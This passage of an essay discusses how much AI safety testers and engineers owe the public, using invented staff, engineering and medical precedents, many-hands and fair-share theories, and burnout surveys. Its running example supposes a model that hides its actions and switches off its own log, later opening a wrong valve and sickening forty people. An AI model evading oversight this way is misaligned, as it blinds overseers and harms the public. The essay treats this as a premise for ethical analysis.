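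*NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes the same disagreement. Some writers want organisations in which people can behave well without being moral heroes. Others reply that individuals have to answer for what they do, because responsibility gets lost so easily in large organisations. These positions are compatible if the first is about what a company should build and the second is about what Ruth should do in the meantime. But people can suffer for acting on the second. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, failed to stop it. After he spoke publicly about the company's part in the disaster, Thiokol treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave, according to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*.

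### What could make the duty stronger?

Alpern's principle ties the duty to a person's position, and people who work on the same model can be in very different positions, as three more invented people show. Karl, a capabilities engineer, trained Ruth's model to operate a computer. Inés reads transcripts for the company at an hourly rate, on a four-month contract with an agency. Sam, a fellow living on a stipend from an outside research programme, wrote the test the model failed.

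AI engineers and researchers may owe more because of their special knowledge. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bridge. Someone who knows no structural engineering can't tell whether it is safe to cross, and has to trust the engineers who designed and inspected it. The public depends on AI testers in much the same way. But this duty follows from what a person knows, whatever her job title. If Inés is the first to notice the gap in the log, she has to tell someone. Sam may be the only person who can say whether his test has a bug. Telling someone usually takes little sacrifice, and once the right people know, knowledge alone doesn't require much more. Karl can't avoid the duty by never opening the results, since on Alpern's account finding out is part of taking care.

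Technical knowledge also has limits. Ruth can measure how often the model hides what it did, but she can't tell from this how often is too often. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns mathematicians that skill in ethics does not come "by osmosis" and that they have to spend time learning it. De George could have made the same point about Ford's engineers, who knew more than anyone about the fuel tank but had no special knowledge of how much money was worth spending to save a life.

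Having helped cause a problem is a better reason to demand sacrifices from someone, and it applies most clearly to Karl. The model can switch off a log partly because he taught it to use a computer. People who helped create a danger have a stronger duty to deal with it than bystanders do, and they can't regard the evenings they spend on it as charity.

A comparison by Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, suggests that this ground applies to Ruth even though she only tests what other people build. A bystander who fails to save a drowning child may deserve blame, but she did not cause the death any more than the billions of people who were elsewhere did. But a lifeguard's failure to act is one of the causes, because if he had not been on duty, another lifeguard would have been there or the beach would have been closed. Ruth's company may likewise feel able to release a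 model on Monday because it has a tester. If she passes the model carelessly, she has contributed to whatever it does next.

The comparison also shows how Ruth can meet the duty without ruining her health. A lifeguard may go home when his shift ends, as long as nobody thinks he is still watching. If Ruth is too tired to continue, she can write that she has read 60 of the 200 transcripts and that the test is unfinished. That takes five minutes, and the people who set the date can then decide what to do next.

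Inés contributes less, and her agency could replace her within days. It is hard to say how much that excuses her, and the same question arises for Karl, who has several hundred colleagues. Sam contributes only if the company relies on his test, and in that case he mainly owes a warning about any bugs he knows of.

Alpern relied partly on voluntary entry, the idea that people who choose dangerous work accept what comes with it. Ruth did choose her job. Gerald Wahr, in the Online Ethics Center's teaching case *What Job You Can Accept*, has much less choice. He is about to graduate in chemical engineering when his father falls seriously ill, and he has moral objections to the only job open to him. If he takes it, we can hardly say he freely accepted every sacrifice it might involve. Inés may be in the same position. Sam chose his fellowship, but he did so to learn, and a programme that admits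 beginners shouldn't expect them to carry the duties of an experienced tester.

It also seems wrong to base all of these duties on voluntary entry. If people owed only what they had signed up for, Karl would owe very little if he had never thought about safety. Ruth, who took her job because she was worried, would owe the most, which would give people a reason to avoid safety jobs. Ruth did agree to test honestly and handle the occasional emergency when she took the job, but Karl's duties come from what he builds, whatever he thought he was agreeing to.

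High pay can support a demand on staff in two different ways. First, it gives the employer a claim to long hours and work on hard problems in return. The public didn't pay Ruth's salary, so the salary gives it no direct claim on her. Second, pay makes some losses easier to bear. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can more easily risk annoying his manager, so a duty that would be too demanding for Inés may not be too demanding for him. Only money he would keep if the company dismissed him counts here, so unvested shares like Ruth's don't. Inés's hourly wage and Sam's stipend don't give anyone much of a claim on their weekends.

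In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) reach a related conclusion about a different duty, that of sharing the benefits of technology. They hold that people who develop a technology have special responsibilities, partly because they take part in and benefit from a human practice. They also reject the assumption that morality can never require substantial sacrifices. But they define "technologists" by their authority to make decisions about a technology, whatever their occupation, so investors and company leaders count too, and the executive who chose Monday for the launch is more of a technologist than Ruth.

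Public trust is the ground that applies most clearly to safety staff. When Ruth signs a safety report, she invites other people to rely on it, and most of them can't check it. Hardly anyone relies on Karl's word in this way, and the public has never heard of Inés. Sam invites some trust if he publishes his test as a sound measure of dangerous behaviour. In *The Right to an Unsafe Car?*, Schlossberger defends a general commitment to safety on similar lines. He allows that a buyer's free choice may sometimes outweigh an engineer's commitment to public safety. But he thinks it is worth losing the chance to save $11 on a Pinto to have engineers who put safety first despite market pressure. His argument supports expecting everyone who designs the car to be reliably committed to safety, which is much less than expecting one of them to make unlimited sacrifices.

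If this is right, Karl has at least as much reason as Ruth to be in the office on Saturday. He helped create the problem, he probably understands it better, and he may have more savings. But companies tend to ask the safety staff to come in, because reading transcripts is in their job description.

None of these grounds covers everything good engineers do. Pritchard (2024), in *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics*, recalls visiting a small firm in Denver that made safety belts for high-rise window washers. The belts easily met the legal standard, but workers sometimes took them off when nobody was looking because the belts slowed them down. The head engineer often spent evenings and weekends, without extra pay, trying to design a belt they would keep on. He did far more than his role required, and he would have broken no duty by going home at five. An employer who held everyone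 else to his standard would be requiring work that he did voluntarily.

### Doctors in an epidemic

Medicine has much longer experience of asking people to take risks for strangers. According to Cleveland State's chapter, medical professionals, unlike ordinary members of the public, must help those in need of treatment. The hard cases arise when treating a patient may kill the doctor. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, required physicians to keep working during an epidemic even at the risk of their own lives. The AMA dropped that sentence from later versions, and by the end of the twentieth century many doctors in rich countries had never had to think about taking such a risk.

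After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new respiratory disease, ethicists argued over whether health workers who stayed away from work had done wrong. Health workers accounted for about a fifth of the roughly 8,000 known cases worldwide, and for more than two fifths of those in Canada. The arguments for a duty to treat were much like those for thinking that AI engineers owe more than other people: doctors can help in ways that others cannot, they chose a job that involves infectious people, and society gives them privileges, including control over who may practise, in return for being available when it needs them. The arguments against were that few dermatologists had agreed to risk dying of an unknown virus, that doctors also have families, and that doctors who die can't treat anyone else.

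In 2004 the American Medical Association adopted a middle position. Physicians must provide urgent care in a disaster even when the risk to them is greater than usual, but they should weigh the immediate benefit to patients against their ability to care for others later. Ruth could similarly weigh the benefit of losing sleep before every release against her ability to do her work later.

Another prominent idea in the debate was reciprocity, the principle that a society owes protection and support to the people it asks to take unusual risks for everyone else. For a nurse in an epidemic, this means masks, training, sick pay, and care for her family if she dies. In 2020, many hospitals ran short of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The British Medical Association advised doctors that they had no binding obligation to provide high-risk services if their employer did not protect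 them properly, which makes protection a condition of the duty. A weaker version of reciprocity holds that doctors must treat patients even without protection, and that society then owes them a debt.

The stronger view seems right for Ruth's weekends. A hospital short of masks in March 2020 could say that the virus had arrived without warning, but Ruth is short of time because of dates her company set. The company could at least promise in writing that no one will lose a job over an honest result. If it refuses her both time and protection, it can't then appeal to her sense of duty. Inés and Sam need smaller things, such as pay for extra hours or a reference that doesn't depend on one supervisor.

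But a failure of reciprocity, such as a lack of protection, weakens a duty to help much more than a duty not to harm. A doctor without a mask may be allowed to stay out of the infectious ward, but the lack of masks doesn't excuse him for treating patients while he knows he is infecting them. Similarly, if Karl believes that his next month's work will make the model dangerous, poor treatment by the company doesn't excuse him for carrying on with it. Ruth likewise may not sign a false report, however badly the company has treated her.

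### Is AI research a profession?

Doctors owe more partly because they belong to a profession, and AI research may not be one. Cleveland State's chapter lists advanced expertise, self-regulation, and service to some public good as the three features of a profession. AI research clearly involves advanced expertise, and many people in it sincerely aim to serve some public good, but the field does not regulate itself. A doctor needs a licence, which a medical board can take away, but anyone a company will hire may train or test a frontier model, and researchers elsewhere have no power to stop them. Most American engineers who work for manufacturers have no licence either, which is one reason the Pinto dispute is a better comparison for AI than medicine is.

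AI researchers have codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, revised its code in 2018. It wanted to put computing workers on a par with doctors, lawyers and other professionals who have their own codes, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). The ACM's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* makes the public good the paramount consideration and requires members to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but the ACM adds that careless reporting can itself do harm, so members should first examine the situation carefully. Machine learning systems call for "extraordinary care", as *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* notes. The ACM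 also means its code to guide students and aspiring practitioners, so it covers Sam.

Members of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, agree to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. The National Academies' *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* gives the example of rules in engineering codes that put public health and safety ahead of a client's confidentiality. Ruth's confidentiality agreement presumably puts confidentiality first.

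These clauses would require all four people to report what they know. They don't settle how much a person must be willing to lose by reporting, which was what De George and Alpern disagreed about. They also bind only those who accept them. Davis argues that engineers acquire most of their responsibilities by taking them on, and that the profession largely determines what those responsibilities are. AI researchers could take on responsibilities together, but so far they have mostly done so individually. Even if Karl never joined either society, he still has the ordinary duty not to contribute to serious harm.

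Courts might hold AI developers to a professional standard even if AI development isn't a profession. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as experts, owe their customers a professional duty of care. It draws on the English medical case *Bolam*, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. The practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny. This test works tolerably well for surgeons, who are spread across thousands of hospitals, but a few companies employ a large share of the people who know how to test a frontier model. If all of those companies allow four days for testing, four days may become accepted practice, and only the logical scrutiny requirement would stop the companies from setting the standard for their own conduct.

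AI engineers and researchers also lack a body that will defend them if they obey the code. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that professional principles need the participation of regulators to be most effective, and the history of engineering suggests why. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about the automatic control of its trains. The IEEE supported them with a legal brief arguing that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. The engineers later settled out of court. The brief was an unusual step for a professional society, and it came after the engineers had lost their jobs. More recently, the IEEE planned its first annual Ethics Week for September 2026 to highlight ethical issues and ways to address them, according to IEEE SSIT's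 *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026*. The event may do some good, but it won't pay the legal costs of engineers who are dismissed for raising concerns.

It would be unfair to demand a doctor's sacrifices from people who have none of a doctor's protection. Ruth must still test honestly, report what she finds and refuse to sign anything false, because those duties come from what she knows, what she contributes to and who relies on her. But her lack of protection weakens the case for requiring her to risk her career on a warning that her employer is free to ignore.

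A licence would probably help Ruth more than a better professional code. If a hospital asks a doctor to falsify a record, she can answer that she could lose the right to practise for signing it, and that any other doctor would run the same risk. That shared risk protects her, because the hospital gains little by replacing her. Ruth can only refuse, and the company can then hand the report to another tester, who has no licence to lose either.

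## How large is one person's share when thousands build the system?

If Ruth refuses to sign and another tester signs instead, the company will release the model, and it may later be hard to say who is to blame for the consequences. Suppose a customer uses the model to run a water plant, and it switches off the log and opens the wrong valve, making forty people ill. Karl taught the model to use a computer. A manager shortened Ruth's result to one line of a summary, a lawyer approved the summary, and an executive approved the release after reading only that summary. Thousands of other people wrote code, labelled data, raised money or sold subscriptions. Nearly all of these people can truthfully say that their part was small.

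### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the results. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official individually, by asking whether her conduct helped to cause the result and whether she acted knowingly and freely.

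Those questions often have answers. Thompson returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), where he pointed out that responsibility depends heavily on how we describe the outcome. Perhaps no one person caused forty people to fall ill, but somebody did cut Ruth's result down to one line. The executive isn't excused by never having seen the full result, either. Thompson held that some mistakes are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, and a summary that leaves out bad news is surely one of them. But he accepted that the harm an organisation does can exceed what we could reasonably blame on its members, even if we add up all their faults.

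*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines the problem more narrowly, as one that arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible. The book also separates five meanings of "responsible". Three concern the past: having to explain what happened, deserving blame for it, and having to make up for it. Two concern the future: having an obligation to see to it that something happens, and having the virtue of taking on such obligations with good judgement.

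Blame for the past and work for the future divide up differently. Davis observes that when more people share a financial penalty, each pays less, but each person's blame and duty to explain their own part may not shrink. If a hundred engineers knowingly sign a false safety report, each of them has told a whole lie. But a hundred people can do in ten hours the work that would take one person a thousand. So Ruth may be fully to blame for a lie she told with ninety-nine others, yet owe only a small part of the work that would make the model safe. She may also owe some of that work without being to blame for anything.

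AI makes all of this harder. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls AI an exacerbated case of the problem of many hands because so many people influence how a system behaves. AI's builders are also less sure than other engineers of what their product will do, since machine learning lets it reach goals without explicit instructions. Karl may not have known that a model he had taught to use a computer would learn to switch off a log.

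### Taking responsibility

Davis doesn't accept many hands, ignorance or the "blind forces" of technology as excuses. He thinks they all rest on the same mistaken idea, that some fact about the situation settles who is responsible. People can also *take* responsibility, and engineers regularly do. Davis adds that many hands is mainly a puzzle for outsiders. An investigator may struggle to find out who approved the summary, but the lawyer who approved it knows.

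His main example is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. It killed three patients and seriously burned three more. The causes included at least two software errors, a faulty switch, obscure error messages, poor testing and, in at least two cases, negligence at the hospitals. The manufacturer investigated and issued a detailed analysis. Not knowing the cause was a reason to investigate, and the manufacturer could start before anyone knew who was at fault because it only had to accept that its machine seemed to be involved. Likewise, if Karl doesn't understand why his model switched off the log, he can try to find out without first settling whether he is to blame.

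Davis concedes that a lone engineer often can't change what her company does, and he considers this a sound excuse for many decisions as long as we think of engineers only as individuals. He responds that a profession can set standards that bind every employer in a market, though AI researchers can't yet rely on a profession to do this.

He also tells a joke about a priest, a lawyer and an engineer whom revolutionaries in Paris are about to guillotine. The blade sticks for the priest, and the executioner lets him go. It sticks again for the lawyer. The engineer lies down, looks up, and shouts, "Stop! I think I see the problem!" Davis thinks we recognise the engineer as someone we could trust with the world's machinery. Engineers as a group gain by being like him, because the public's trust brings them well-paid work, but the engineer in the joke gets none of that money. Davis expressly declines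 to say whether engineers have taken on too much. His argument shows that Ruth can take responsibility for a problem that thousands of people made, but not how many hours of work she owes.

### A thousand hours

Suppose that before its next release, a company has to check all the code that records what its models do. The review will take 1,000 hours, and 100 engineers share the duty to do it, so each will work ten hours if everybody takes part. Only 20 turn up. If they work ten hours each, 800 hours of the review will be left undone. To finish it themselves, they would each have to work 50 hours.

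Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) treats doing good as a shared project in which each person owes only a fair part of what the group should do. Under this fair-share principle, a person's part does not grow, however many others fail to do theirs.

Murphy thought the usual complaint that morality demands too much was little more than a defence of the status quo, and his principle doesn't limit how demanding a person's own share can be. If the review needed 100,000 hours, each engineer's fair share would be 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The principle only exempts Ruth from doing other people's shares.

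Fair shares needn't be equal, either. Suppose 25 of the 100 engineers wrote the recording code, and we think they therefore owe twice as much time as the rest. Each of them would owe 16 hours and each of the other 75 would owe eight, which again adds up to 1,000 hours.

### Who should do the other 800 hours?

The simplest argument for taking up the slack is about the people whom a faulty model could hurt. Murphy's defenders think it unfair that Ruth should suffer because 80 colleagues failed to do their part. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a philosopher's blog post, replies that those in need shouldn't suffer for other people's moral failings either, and that they stand to lose far more. The post is about people who desperately need aid, but its point also applies to the forty people who drank the water.

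Peter Singer describes a version of the pond case in which ten adults stand by while ten children are drowning. Each adult could save all ten, but nine walk away. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, ask whether it matters that the nine chose to leave rather than being blocked by a falling tree. Most people think the last adult should save all ten children in either case, as long as the sacrifice required of her is reasonable.

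Kugelberg and Stemplowska also see a problem with fixing anyone's share in advance. Murphy has to work out the shares at a particular moment, but people reach a pond one after another, and engineers join and leave a company every week. Shares also change with what others do. If one adult pulls out all ten children, the other nine have no one left to save. If a colleague wrote a program over the holidays that did 600 hours of the review, nobody would think Ruth still owed ten hours. With 400 hours left among 100 people, she would owe four. If her share can fall because somebody else did more, anyone who says it can't rise when others do less needs to explain why.

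The philosopher David Miller disagrees. He argues that people who fail to help, unlike fallen trees, are responsible for their failures, and that we shouldn't shift the burden of those failures to people who did their part. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that if everyone knows the conscientious will make up any shortfall, a person who feels like staying at home will be tempted to tell herself that the work will get done without her.

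Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that Ruth is being treated unfairly. Murphy and Miller blame the principle that requires her to do more, but Finley blames her absent colleagues. He calls what they do burden dumping and says it wrongs both the people the review would have protected and the 20 who have to work longer. An absentee may answer that her ten hours would have saved each of the 20 only thirty minutes. Finley replies that her failure, together with the others' similar failures, was enough to put 40 extra hours on each person who came.

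Finley answers Cohen by separating two meanings of "expect". The absent engineers can expect Ruth to cover for them, meaning they can predict it, but she and the others can still expect them to come, meaning they ought to. So the absentees are in the wrong even if the work gets done. This is a good reply to someone looking for a moral excuse, but it won't necessarily get anyone to come in. Finley says he has nothing to add if Cohen's point is merely psychological.

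The psychological point matters a great deal in a company. Suppose there are eight releases a year, each needing a review of this size, and a fair share is 80 hours a year. If 20 people do all the work, each spends 400 hours a year on it, or ten full weeks, and their colleagues learn that nothing happens to people who stay away. If five of the 20 then give up, the other 15 face almost 67 hours each per release, which will probably lead a few more to give up. Eventually, the principle that got the first review finished may leave nobody willing to do the reviews.

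Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, seems to offer the best way to weigh these arguments. Two people, Jane and John, come across two drowning children, and each could easily save one. John refuses. By Horton's reading, Murphy holds that Jane needn't save the second child, which hardly anyone can believe. Horton thinks the unfairness of having to do John's share does count, and counts for more as the extra burden grows, though many philosophers have concluded from such cases that it doesn't count at all. It is a weak objection when Jane only has to get wet twice, but it could be decisive if she had to make a much larger sacrifice, even if the benefit to others were still great.

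Murphy himself doubted that this was unfairness in the ordinary sense, since the rule asks the same of everyone. Horton answers with an example in which a warden promises a prisoner extra food for a month's work, then demands another month. The prisoner can call this unfair even if the warden cheats every other prisoner too.

On Horton's view, Ruth should probably do most of her 50 hours the first time, if the danger is serious and she can spread them over a few weeks. By the end of the year, she would have worked 320 hours more than her share, and her objection would be much stronger.

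As Stemplowska describes Miller's position, nobody may force a person to do more than her fair share, though she may still have a humanitarian obligation to do it. By the same distinction, Ruth may owe the public some of the other 800 hours, but her manager has little standing to demand them because he could have told the 80 absent people to come in.

The review differs from the pond in two ways. First, Murphy's principle limits duties to help, but not the duty not to harm. Karl wrote some of the code himself. If he puts it into a product without checking it, he risks harming others, and the absence of 80 colleagues doesn't entitle him to stop at ten hours. He could instead keep his code out of the release until somebody has checked it.

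The other difference from rescuing drowning children is that a company can usually delay a release. If it did, twenty people working ten hours a week on the review would finish it in five weeks.

### Higher stakes

Suppose the recording code is one of the last defences against a model that could help to kill millions of people. On Horton's view this clearly changes the result, because 40 extra hours are trivial compared with such a loss. Murphy's limit looks least plausible in this case. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that the limit may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. That exception would cover Ruth's first review but not her eighth.

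But high stakes raise everybody's duties, as Alpern's principle implies. They give the absent 80 a far stronger reason to turn up, and the company a far stronger reason to make them. The principle doesn't require Ruth to work their hours as well as her own.

High stakes also make Cohen's worry more serious, because the greater the danger, the more confidently the 80 can predict that the 20 will deal with it. If managers can describe every release as a possible catastrophe, the same people will always have to do the extra work, and the fair share will never limit what managers can ask of them.

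What the extra hours would achieve also matters. If a model needs only one gap in its records to hide what it does, checking a fifth of the code may provide much less than a fifth of the protection. The 20 then have a strong reason to check all of it if they can. If they can't, another hundred hours may achieve very little, and they would do better to spend the time arguing for a delay.

Catastrophic stakes can justify asking a few people to do far more than their share for a while, but they are a poor reason to rely on those people permanently. A company that took the danger seriously wouldn't want its last defence to depend on the same 20 people being healthy and willing every six weeks.

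### Whose duty is it?

It would be strange if the 100 engineers owed the public a review but the company owed it nothing. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends the view, which he developed with Philip Pettit, that some organisations are agents in their own right. A company can have goals, form beliefs about its surroundings and act on both. It is also fit to be held responsible if it can judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, can get the information it needs, and controls its own choices. Most large companies could meet these conditions with the right procedures.

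Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running it was sloppy at every level. Yet the law focused on individual guilt, and it held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If the company was an agent, the company itself could be blamed.

List also shows how a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. His example is a court with three judges, but the same could happen with three executives. Suppose they vote separately on whether the tests covered the main dangers, whether the failures were minor and whether the repair works, and their company's rule is to release the model if the answer to all three questions is yes.

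| | Tests covered the main dangers? | Failures were minor? | Repair works? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executive B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

All three executives think the company should hold the model back, but the company releases it. We can hardly explain this decision by what the executives wanted.

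Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to find a gap in individual responsibility in such cases. Any of the three executives could have pointed out that the group was about to do something none of them believed in, and somebody chose the voting rule. List allows for some of this. He thinks individuals can be responsible if they knowingly act for the organisation, as managers do, if they authorise what it does, as directors and shareholders do, or if they design it, as founders do. An executive may well have all three roles. Karl owns some shares, so he is an authoriser in a very small way. Ruth has a bigger part when she signs a safety report in the company's name.

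Thompson had a different worry about blaming organisations. If we hold only the company responsible, then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. And a company can't reform itself unless particular people do the work.

With that caution, treating the company as the main holder of the duty matters a lot for Ruth. A company that owes the public 1,000 hours of checking can assign 100 engineers ten paid hours each, hire more people, or postpone the release, and it should do these things before it asks anyone for a weekend. It is also less clear that the absent 80 are shirkers. Finley counts people as burden dumpers only if they had a fair opportunity to do their part. An engineer whose manager filled her week with launch work may not have had one, and in that case the manager may be the person who dumped the burden on Ruth.

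A team usually has too little power to bear the whole duty. Ruth's team has goals and procedures, but if it can't hire anyone or move a date, it doesn't control whether the review gets enough people or time. The team can be obliged to report honestly how much of the review it has finished, but not to finish it.

The AI industry has the opposite problem, with plenty of power but no way to make decisions as a whole. List compares unorganised groups to pedestrians in a stampede, who have no common procedure for making decisions and so can't be an agent. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* goes further and argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its individual members. But van de Poel and his co-authors describe an in-between case, the "occasional collection", whose members have no common aim yet can reasonably be expected to organise to prevent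 harm. The frontier AI companies fit this description well, since they are few, they know one another, and their staff often move between them. Competition gives each company a reason to wait for the others, but they can still talk to one another.

A state already has a way of making decisions, and it can bind every company at once, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. List suggests that governments could refuse to license powerful organisations that can't show they have the procedures a responsible agent needs. On this view, if the ferry company really was too disorganised to be responsible for anything, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry. Largely the same would apply to an AI company that couldn't say who was in charge of its safety review.

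If the state does nothing, the companies still have their duties. The argument for taking up slack applies more strongly to them than to Ruth, who could lose sleep and time with her six-year-old. A company can spend more than its share on safety without that kind of sacrifice, provided it doesn't get the extra work by exhausting its staff.

### What one person still owes

Karl can't forget about the duty even if it belongs to the company, and the philosopher Stephanie Collins has explained why. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* she accepts that one person can't have a duty to do what only a group could do, but argues that individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could do it. Her later book *Group Duties* describes this as a duty to respond to what the others are doing, with the aim of producing the result or creating an organisation that can.

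Across the industry, where no such organisation exists, this might mean that engineers from several companies agree on how much checking a release needs. Inside a company the organisation already exists, so a different idea is more useful. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that people can acquire duties as members of a group that has duties of its own. Her example is the citizens of rich states, who should contribute to what their state owes and also try to get it to do more of what it should. Ruth and Karl can likewise each put in ten hours and press the company to provide the other 80.

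Pressing the company may well be the better use of their time. Suppose Ruth spends five hours persuading ten more engineers to join. Each person's work falls from 50 hours to about 33, which saves the original 20 more than 330 hours in total. She can also say openly what she would do if others joined, in line with Collins's view that people have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Ruth might promise ten hours whatever happens, and another fifteen if forty people sign up, because 1,000 hours among forty is 25 each. That promise gives her colleagues a reason to join, while silently working 50 hours would discourage them. Staff letters and unions coordinate people in the same way on a larger scale.

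She should ask for a change in how the work is organised as well as for more people to do it. For organisations in which nobody is clearly responsible, Thompson proposed naming particular people as overseers to watch for faults in the way the organisation works and get them corrected. He criticised the official commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. Its report contained phrases such as "information was not shared", from which a reformer can't learn whose job needs to change. Thompson admitted that appointing an overseer adds yet another person to those already involved, but if the overseer neglects the job, we know whom to blame.

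The job has to be one that a person can do. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty attached to a role should be clear, proportionate to the need, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer shouldn't have to deliver a product on time if that would mean neglecting its safety. "Ruth will make sure the model is safe" fails these tests, because nobody can say when she has finished and she can't stop the release. "Ruth will report every Thursday how many hours of the review remain, and the head of engineering will assign people to do them" is much better, because it gives the duty to find the hours to someone who can find them.

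How much effort each person owes to such a change depends on what they can do. An executive can create the post of overseer with one email. Karl, whom the launch team needs, can probably get a meeting about it. Inés, with two months left on her contract, may owe only a truthful answer when someone asks whether the reviewers have enough time. Sam can publish how long his test takes to run properly, so companies can't easily claim to have run it in an afternoon.

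All of them may fail. Finley imagines a poisoned man who needs an antidote made from two ingredients. Smith has one and Jones has the other. Smith refuses to give up his. Jones rushes over with hers and begs him to change his mind, but the man dies. Finley blames Smith, not Jones, for the death, although neither could have saved the man alone. If Ruth does her hours, asks for help and tells the company that 800 hours remain, she is in Jones's position, and an executive who releases the model anyway can't claim he didn't know the work was unfinished.

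## What does the work cost in time and health, and when do longer hours stop helping?

The 20 engineers who did all of their company's log reviews each spent 400 hours a year on them. If they did the reviews on top of their ordinary jobs, they would work an average of about eight extra hours a week, and far more just before a release. Whether a company can fairly ask for this depends partly on how such weeks affect people's health, and on how much useful checking a tired engineer does in the last few hours.

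### A survey of about eighty people

The best-known figures on strain in the field come from a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He described the results in a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers tackling global problems. Of the respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilty. Just over half (52%) thought their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

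Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. A couple of respondents complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved since they started the work. One of them had felt hopeless before, and doing something about the problem had largely relieved that feeling.

Summaries usually put the sample at about 80 people, but Greenberg gave a range of 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. The figures cover more than AI safety staff, since respondents included people who work on animal welfare or build the effective altruism community. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

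With a random sample of 80, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But Greenberg did not say how his team found the respondents, and bias in who chose to answer is a larger concern. People who are struggling may have been keener to answer, which would make the figures too high, while people who burned out and left the field probably never saw the survey, which would make the figures too low. "Burnout" could also mean anything from losing some motivation to being too stressed to function. So the survey is decent evidence that strain is common in this community, but its 59% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many safety staff are burned out.

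On 22 September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported more serious cases, in which several staff at the UK AI Security Institute went on sick leave with stress amid tight testing deadlines. They were also receiving psychological help, according to Бабель's Ukrainian summary of the report. A former employee said the latest jump in capabilities had especially alarmed the specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry, partly because models could now help to create viruses with no counterpart in nature. The report shows that the work has made some people ill, but we can't tell from it how large the risk is for a new recruit, because "several" is not a rate and other public bodies with hard deadlines also have staff off sick with stress.

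### Fear of catastrophe, or an ordinary hard job?

The institute's staff had frightening work as well as hard deadlines, and people in the field disagree about which does more damage.

Some people blame the subject itself for making it hard to stop working. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that their patients can get stuck in a state of low-grade emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. Someone who thinks everyone may die within a decade always has a reason to work another hour. One respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the world's need is effectively unlimited.

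A forum commenter, zsolt kelly bene, suggested instead that the distress comes from a familiar kind of workplace for ambitious young people, which AI safety has recreated, with long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. On this view, people in the field have an obvious motive to attribute their distress to the exceptional importance of their work. The commenter compared Greenberg's results with figures for early-career academics, who have similar complaints even though most of them don't think their subject threatens their lives.

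The academic figures come from real studies, but their questions don't closely match Greenberg's. In a 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's 45% is slightly lower, even though it also counts people who only thought of cutting back. 54% of his respondents ticked a box for anxiety or worry about their work, while a pooled analysis of nine studies found clinically significant anxiety symptoms in 17% of doctoral students, which is a very different measure. The same analysis pooled 16 studies on depression and found clinically significant symptoms in 24%. Since Greenberg found few clinical disorders, doctoral students may well be worse off.

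One reply to the comparison was that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. It argued that if safety staff are just as distressed without those problems, something about the subject must be distressing them. But job security in AI safety is not very good either, at least for fellows like Sam, who wrote the test that Ruth's model failed. zsolt kelly bene answered with figures on what happens to such fellows.

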